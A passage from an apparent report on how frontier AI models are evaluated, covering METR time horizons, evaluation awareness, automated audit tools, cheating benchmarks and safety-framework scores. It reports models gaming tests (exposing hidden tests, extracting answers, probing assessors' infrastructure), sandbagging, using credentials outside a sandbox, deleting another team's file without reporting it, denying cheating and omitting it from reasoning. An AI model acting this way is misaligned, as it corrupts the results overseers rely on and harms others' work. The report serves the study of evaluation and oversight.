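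The exercise tested few models and few variations, so its finding that instructions hardly matter is weaker than the 2024 finding that they can matter a lot. Together the exercises suggest that competent institutes can reach the same result if they share code and logs, but that publishing only a benchmark's name and a score is not enough for others to reproduce the score.

### When a model cheats on the test

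METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, uses a measure called the time horizon. It collects software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. After testing a model on all of them, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the model itself works. OpenAI considers this a good example of a standardised test, because METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for the models it compares. When METR changed its infrastructure, it retested the models.

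The method ran into trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with these runs:

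| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The same set of runs gives a horizon of from about a day and a half to nearly seven working weeks of human work, depending on how runs in which the model took a shortcut are counted. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it may also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which determine whether a model's horizon is long.

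METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared under a non-disclosure agreement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test could not establish it, and part of the evidence METR used instead came from OpenAI itself.

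In an earlier case, human review did produce a usable estimate. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from "reward hacking", or getting credit through a shortcut. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An unreviewed score can therefore be wrong by about a factor of two.

Models from developers other than OpenAI also cheat, and on tasks other than METR's. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and that all five tried to cheat in at least some of them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the test software for answers.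 More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

In one case, UK AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and set off a security alert when it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet in an attempt to get into AISI's test infrastructure. No harm resulted, but UK AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. A broken task usually just produces a low score, but with a capable and persistent agent it can also create a security problem for the assessor.

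Cheating on tests affects predictions about real use in two opposite ways. It inflates estimates of ability, so a model may be less capable than its score indicates. It is also bad behaviour, and a model that breaks a test's rules to finish a task may do the same at work. The rate of cheating in tests probably doesn't carry over directly to real use, because METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also influences it.

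METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI told METR about them. This suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a future model has a clean record, it might behave better or it might have learned to avoid detection, and METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't distinguish between the two without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

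### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a private assessor that studies deception by AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that models with high scores would be deleted. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag when it finds a reason to, but gives little idea of how often this happens without such a note.

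OpenAI summarises a similar experiment that Apollo later ran on GPT-5.5. The model learned that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. It still answered every question correctly on two sandbagging tests and scored 99.6% on a third. Taken alone, these scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the written record of its intermediate steps. In 52% of the samples, compared with 0% in control versions, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended.

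The scenario that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag also made it suspect a test. It may have answered correctly because it does not tend to sandbag, or because it recognised that it was being tested for sandbagging. The result makes sandbagging in that experiment very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a situation it takes to be real.

A model can sandbag, or hide an ability it has, but it can't display one it lacks except by cheating. A high score that survives a check for cheating is informative even if the model detected the test. Low scores are less reliable, yet developers rely on them to argue that a model is safe to release. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report takes the possibility of sandbagging seriously. Anthropic says a model could underperform on dangerous-capability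 tests because a person told it to, or by its own choice, for instance to improve its chances of release.

Tests of behaviour have a harder problem, because a good result is easy to fake. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show that the model believed this or behaved differently as a result. The obvious way to measure any effect on behaviour is to compare runs in which the model considers the possibility with runs in which it doesn't. But at 96%, only about 40 runs in 1,000 would be in the second group, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways.

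Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator examines the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge scores whether a sense of being tested influenced a real choice. For three earlier Claude models, the shares were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often this happens but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, because a reader can't correct a test result for a bias of unknown size and direction.

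Running more tests reduces sampling error, but not the uncertainty that arises when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The margin of sampling error is under one percentage point, but Anthropic also says that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

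Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. If this held generally, tests would always understate misbehaviour, and assessors could treat every measured rate as a minimum.

OpenAI found the opposite in one of the few direct comparisons with real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested whether agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks, and compared six models' test results with similar situations in real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to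 Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

This seems to be because the models often guessed wrong about the purpose of the test. They mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and in 4.6–23.5% of real cases. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, since ignoring the warning would have been the safe choice in such a test.

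These figures are correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an intervention. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. This is fairly strong evidence that a model's belief about a test's purpose affects what it does. The size of the gap is less certain, because the real cases only roughly matched the test cases and the study covered six models.

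Evaluation awareness can therefore bias a test in either direction, and the bias differs from model to model, so an assessor can't remove it with a standard correction. Comparisons between models are more reliable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, in the same study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Such a test can give a developer some indication of whether a new model is an improvement, but estimating how often the model will ignore a warning after release requires other evidence.

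### Remedies and the evidence for them

Fuller reporting is the simplest remedy. OpenAI proposes that an evaluation report state the claim the test supports, what the tasks measure, the model and safeguards tested, the harness, the budget, and how the assessor looked for cheating, contamination, refusals and sandbagging. It also asks outside assessors to run at least one baseline through Codex. OpenAI has a commercial interest in Codex, but a stronger harness is more likely to expose a dangerous ability than to hide it. The guidance leaves open how outside assessors should test a model's tendency to misbehave, which are the tests that evaluation awareness makes least reliable.

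*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published results omitted at least one basic setting that another team would need to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported results, so they could not be compared with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The collection covers public benchmarks of all kinds, so tests of dangerous abilities may be better or worse documented.

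There is some evidence that openness helps. In the 2024 joint exercise, the three institutes resolved the gap in mathematics once they had shared their work, but they needed code, logs and transcripts to do it. A form that listed the benchmark and the temperature would not have revealed a fault in the software that read the answers. The American testing centre has since drafted best practices for automated benchmarks, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. A good test of any such standard would be to give several institutes the same model and the written protocol, and compare their scores before they talk to each other.

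Validity checks have the clearest record of changing results. Reviewers halved the estimate for GPT-5.4, and in the joint exercise they found faulty virtual machines that were not apparent from the scores. These checks are slow because someone has to read long transcripts. UK AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated those results. It also uses an AI monitor to flag suspicious runs, but warns that the monitor may miss some. Even when reviewers find cheating, they may not be able to tell how the model would have done without it. METR found a great deal of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and could not determine from this how the model would have done on those tasks otherwise.

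Asking a model whether it cheated takes less effort than other ways of checking, but it doesn't work well. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Without access to reasoning traces, Apollo would have seen only GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores and would have had no reason to doubt that they applied to real use. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5. But traces are incomplete evidence. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the step in which it cheated. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

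Traces may also become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model in AISI's pre-release tests. They found that many are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers can slow this by not training models against their written reasoning, since a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training.

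Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, a second model imitates the tools' responses. OpenAI says this method, Deployment Simulation, has exposed blind spots in its traditional evaluations and influenced decisions about release. Inconsistencies in the imitated responses can still reveal the simulation, and OpenAI expects models to get better at noticing.

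Established developers can also run realistic tests more easily than others can. User conversations are private, so companies usually can't share them, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally have no access to this kind of evidence. A new developer may have no past conversations to replay.

The best way to check a test is to compare its prediction with what happens after release, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the difference regularly. This can show within weeks whether a test of common behaviour, such as ignoring warnings, predicts anything, but the gravest harms are too rare for this method to work.

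## Tests run on many developers' models at once

Small developers that can't build good tests can use tests built by others. An outside group can run the same test on any model it can access, so the work of designing it serves many developers and readers can compare the results.

### The same cheating test for every model

Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary they should respect. This benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished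 without reporting it.

| Models | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is much less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as a 95% interval from 140 independent runs, so the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra could be due to chance.

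Even the low cheating rates matter in practice. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances a day would cheat five or six times a week.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a similar test called CheatBench in October 2026, and its figures are much higher. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11% for Opus 5.5, 39% for the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. The 11% for Opus 5.5 is well outside Gray Swan's interval, but that interval covers only sampling error within Gray Swan's own test, and the Center for AI Safety chose different scenarios. The rankings also differ. OpenAI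 took the first four places in Gray Swan's, but because Muse Spark came second in CheatBench, any OpenAI model on that list must have cheated at least 39% of the time. The two groups may have tested different OpenAI models, so the rankings don't clearly contradict each other.

In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from at least 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to at least 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

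Shared tests are therefore better for finding large differences between models than for setting a numerical threshold for release. Grok ranked at or near the bottom on both tests, which is hard to dismiss. But a rule against releasing any model that cheats more than 10% of the time would allow the release of Opus 5.5 based on Gray Swan's test and block it based on CheatBench.

Models also rank differently depending on the danger tested. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers getting through 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Averaging the cheating and injection results into one safety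 score would hide how a model did on each, which buyers need to know.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to developers. It has built 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its full data for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least look for signs of favouritism.

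### Questions that developers haven't seen

Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, and CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, developed a chemistry benchmark called DualChem and kept its questions private to avoid contamination. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions that experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. They cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and most have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate. The best reached about 67%.

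With 600 questions, the sampling margin on a 50% score is about ±4 points, which is narrow for a test of dangerous knowledge. But this margin assumes that the questions are a fair sample of all similar questions, and experts who pick questions by hand can't guarantee that. NIST now asks evaluators to distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions. The two can differ and need separate calculations, as Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

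DualChem also tested whether models refuse more often when a question carries high risk and little benefit. Scale expected that they would, but found no such relationship. Models usually answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dual-use, and their ratings of how serious questions were differed greatly from the experts' ratings.

Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the aim was to study how much a novice gains from a model. A question set can't measure that directly, and only a trial with people would show how a DualChem score relates to real help. If a procedure has ten steps and a model gets each one right 67% of the time, independently, it will get all ten right in less than 2% of attempts. At 90% per step, the figure is about 35%. Real steps aren't independent, and a user can try again or ask somebody else, so the relation between score and real help could be stronger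 or weaker than this calculation suggests.

The partnership began in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, came out more than a year later. Scale says it could build similar tests for any field the government cares about. Adding another model to the 30 in DualChem should be quick, but each new field needs its own experts, questions and review.

NIST has built a more general platform for withheld tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that it opened in July 2026. Data owners can submit a private dataset with a task, and NIST tells them how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others, but NIST doesn't let anyone train on the test data. The first tasks are for models that handle both images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. They measure performance rather than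 harm, but the platform could also host tests of dangerous abilities.

Keeping questions secret is harder when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. The tester needs either a binding promise that the developer won't keep the data, or a copy of the model to run elsewhere. For open-weight models, the American centre looked for outside hosts. According to Hansen, in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, it wanted vendors that could set up newly released models quickly, handle sudden increases in use and delete the test data.

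### How an AI-run audit works

Fixed questions reveal little about what an agent does over a long task. Staging such tasks by hand is slow, so developers have begun to give the work to other models. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). An audit with Petri runs as follows:

1. A person writes a "seed", a short description of a situation. In one, the model under test advises a wealth-management firm and finds files showing that tomorrow's update will make it push risky investments to raise fees.
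2. An "auditor" model turns the seed into a scene. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, and invents tools along with the results they return.
3. The target responds and the auditor adapts. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach.
4. A "judge" model reads the transcript, picks out the important passages, and scores the target from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user or trying to preserve itself.
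5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revise the seeds.

Anthropic tested 14 models from several developers with 111 seeds. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 scorings for each tested model. Reading all 7,770 transcripts at 15 minutes each would take one person about a year of full-time work.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool related to the more exploratory Petri, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. In four stages, a model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, plays the user and tools in each scenario, and judges the transcripts. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more out of 10. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, making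 19,200 in total. They say the benchmarks took only a few days to devise, refine and generate.

To test whether Bloom could detect real differences, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd traits, such as flattery, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed to about the same degree. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour that a model shows freely, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a model trying to hide something.

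### How far AI graders agree with people

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next at 0.75. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of transcripts and d is the difference between the two ranks of each one. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical.

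The 0.86 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from only 40 transcripts, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. A judge that scored every transcript two points too low could still get a perfect 1, yet it would move many conversations below the threshold of 7. Opus and the human graders agreed best at the top and bottom of the scale, which eases this concern somewhat. But the team had chosen transcripts from across the whole range, which makes ranking easier than in a normal test, where nearly all the scores are low. It had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the two Claude models that then ranked highest.

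Rare behaviour is a harder test of a grader. Suppose 5 of 1,000 transcripts contain serious misconduct, and a grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 24 transcripts, of which only four or five contain serious misconduct. People can read those 24 in a day or two, but they won't read the other 976, so they probably won't find any case the grader missed.

A model used as a judge may also favour models from its own developer. When GPT-5 was the judge, it rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other developers' models. Anthropic calls the evidence of this bias slight, and averaged the five judges' ratings to reduce its effect. Averaging doesn't help when all five judges miss the same problem, which could easily happen with models trained on similar text in similar ways.

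AI graders are easier to trust on questions of fact, such as whether an agent edited a test file, than on questions of judgment, such as whether it was right to send a patient's records to a doctor. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared AI judges with human reviewers on programming tasks that were easy to cheat on, and found the judges highly effective in unambiguous cases. In the governments' joint test of agents, where the question was often whether an action was acceptable, AI judges disagreed with people on about a quarter of cases.

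The test scenes are often unconvincing. Some of Petri's messages carried dates from 2024, which a newer model could recognise as false. Its simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real people do, and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Such clues help models recognise that they are being tested. They can also make a model act out a story. Some models tried to report a company to outsiders for dumping clean water in the ocean, although, according to the files, the water was harmless.

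Changing the auditor can also change the result. Gupta and colleagues had several models play the user in the same scenarios. A model instructed to grow steadily more cheerful scored about six points above its ordinary version when Opus 4.1 played the user, but about one point above it when GPT-5 did. Their rankings of models on one behaviour stayed fairly stable when they changed the length of the conversation, but less so when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned.

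Two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, often formatted tool calls incorrectly when Anthropic accessed them through an outside service. Evaluators therefore have to confirm that each model works in the test harness before comparing its scores with those of other models.

### Shared testing software

Petri runs on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute that can run the same test on most developers' models. METR has released Hawk, a platform for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes a US Energy Department testbed where power companies can upload models and compare how well they resist attack.

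The main saving is in engineering time. Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning, then rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. Rebuilding a known experiment is easier than designing one, so this probably overstates the saving on new work. Still, a small developer that starts with Inspect and a library of seeds avoids months of building the underlying software. *Inspect Petri* now offers more than 170 seeds. Meridian Labs maintains it with a team at the UK institute, so Anthropic no longer controls the test that other companies use on their models.

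Software can also help people read test logs. NIST describes an AI tool that the American centre built to search its logs, which revealed several cases of agents finding leaked solutions or gaming the grader.

Shared code can hide faults. In the first joint government exercise, the institutes discovered a fault because their mathematics scores disagreed. If all three had used the same faulty software, they would have agreed on the wrong score. A few separately written versions of the most important tests would be worth the duplicated effort.

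### Work that shared tests don't replace

Draft guidance from NIST is roughly right about which tasks suit automated benchmarks. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, these benchmarks work best on tasks that are structured, checkable and stable, and less well on tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people.

Finding new kinds of danger is not a structured or stable task. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were good at varying a scenario they were given but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch, so people had to supply the ideas. Newer models may well be better at this, but someone would still have to decide which of their scenarios matter.

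Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, has been done on a large scale. Gray Swan (2025) and the UK institute ran a month-long public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success. In a later contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least some attacks succeeded against every model, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. Crowds are evidently a cheap way to find weaknesses in safeguards. They can't replace specialists in biological weapons, because few people have that knowledge and nobody should invite the public to test a helpful-only model on the subject.

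Human uplift studies are the hardest tests to scale to many models. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers need about 200 people with the model and 200 without it. Running such a study on the roughly 30 models tested on DualChem would take about 6,200 people, even with one comparison group for all the models.

The dangers that one laboratory can test for across many models tend to be those it can recreate on a computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication, but not chemical or biological weapons.

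Judging whether a risk is acceptable also requires facts that no shared test provides, such as how a company uses its models internally and whether its monitoring works. When METR assessed the risk from agents inside four leading companies in early 2026, it gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave. It relied more on real incidents, confidential information and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the company's monitors.

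### Running shared tests before release

Most cross-developer tests use models that are already public, because that is when outsiders can get them. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some filters relaxed, but even this exchange covered only public models. It also depended on goodwill between competitors. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

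These tests would work just as well before release. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private tests that compare a developer's unreleased versions with each other and with rival models. A developer that buys such a test can keep a bad result private.

To publish comparable results by launch day, a tester would need a nearly final version of the model at least several days before then, ideally with and without its safeguards. The tester would also need secure access that keeps the test questions private, and an agreement that the developer can't block publication. Developers often keep adjusting a model until the last moment, so the tester should repeat the automated tests on the version that customers get. This takes little effort, and a large change in the scores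 would be a reason to examine the model again.

Early access matters most for open-weight models. The American centre sought hosts for models that developers had already released, and by the time a tester has one running, thousands of people may have downloaded it. Testers could still warn users about a bad result, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

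## What developers assess and publish

Shared tests can measure a model, but they show little about how its developer decided to release it. To understand that decision, outsiders rely mostly on the developer's own safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. Several research groups have scored these documents, and the three leading American companies scored much higher than the rest.

### Scores for safety frameworks

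*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and took a weighted average. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may" do something.

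The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal that older industries took decades to reach. A fairer comparison is a framework that copied the best commitment any AI company has made on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where that framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. To improve governance, companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking.

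None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger that weren't already on its list. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining its approach to elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability, while five companies scored zero.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers what companies do. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators.

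| Developer | Framework score, 2025 | Overall index score (maximum 4.3), July 2026 | Index grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | No framework | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 0.47 | F |
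| Mistral | No framework | 0.33 | F |

The overall index score also covers matters such as military contracts and lawsuits over suicides, so the last column better reflects the quality of pre-release assessment. Even the companies that lead in that column have a large gap in their assessments. According to the institute, none of the nine companies ran a human uplift study on the flagship model the index examined.

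The two rankings differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and Meta's contained firmer promises to work out how a model could lead to a catastrophe. The index also gives credit for tests a company has run, and Google DeepMind has run more. One caveat to the framework scores is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%.

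Neither study could check what happens inside a company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scores will be too low for a developer that tests carefully but publishes a short framework, and too high for one that ignores the commitments in its framework. A company can also earn points for a threshold that is far too high to catch anything. A missing document therefore doesn't prove that a developer skipped the assessment, and even a complete document may describe a poor one.

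### Transparency indices

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators to measure how much 13 developers disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, a significant decline from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of that decline may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored four developers for the first time. Two of those four, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each, and without them the average would have been about 45.

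Many of the indicators concern training data or environmental impact, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean that a company hides its safety tests. But Stanford HAI found that xAI shared nothing about the risks of its models or what it did to reduce them.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reached almost the opposite result, with xAI among the best documented developers at about 80%. They built a program that searches the web for a model's documentation and uses a majority vote of three language models to judge whether the documentation covers each topic in detail, in passing or not at all. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

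The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the Stanford index scores a company on a wide range of disclosures, while the Atlas scores individual models and gives 45 of its 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks. Mamirov and colleagues also looked at the documentation for Grok 4.1, a later xAI model, and found that it concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge. xAI could therefore do badly on the first measure and well on the second, and a regulator who consulted only one would get a misleading picture of the company.

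The Atlas is more useful for finding topics that developers leave out. Each model could earn 4 points for documenting deceptive behaviour, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available. These scores are an easy way to find developers that publish nothing on deception. They can't be used to distinguish a good deception test from a poor one, because a long description of a weak test would still count as detailed.

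### Chinese developers and Mistral

The three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), had not published safety frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never promised one. Z.ai had promised one at Seoul, as had Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute, but none of these six had published one when Stelling and colleagues did their study.

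The Chinese companies differ more than their grades suggest. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and has procedures for incidents and for threats from internal use. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The experts found little comparable at DeepSeek.

Low grades for the Chinese companies partly reflect how the index gathers evidence. American and European companies tend to set their own rules and publish them, while a Chinese company may have obligations under national laws, local rules and technical standards that it doesn't describe to foreign readers. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. The experts still objected to Z.ai's and Alibaba's reliance on government guidance, which one called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The criticism is reasonable with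 regard to loss of control, but it doesn't show how much testing these companies do for the authorities.

Mistral came last in the index, and the experts found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier models. But the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral could have filed one that the public hasn't seen and that was not counted in the index.

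### Open-weight models and the people who modify them

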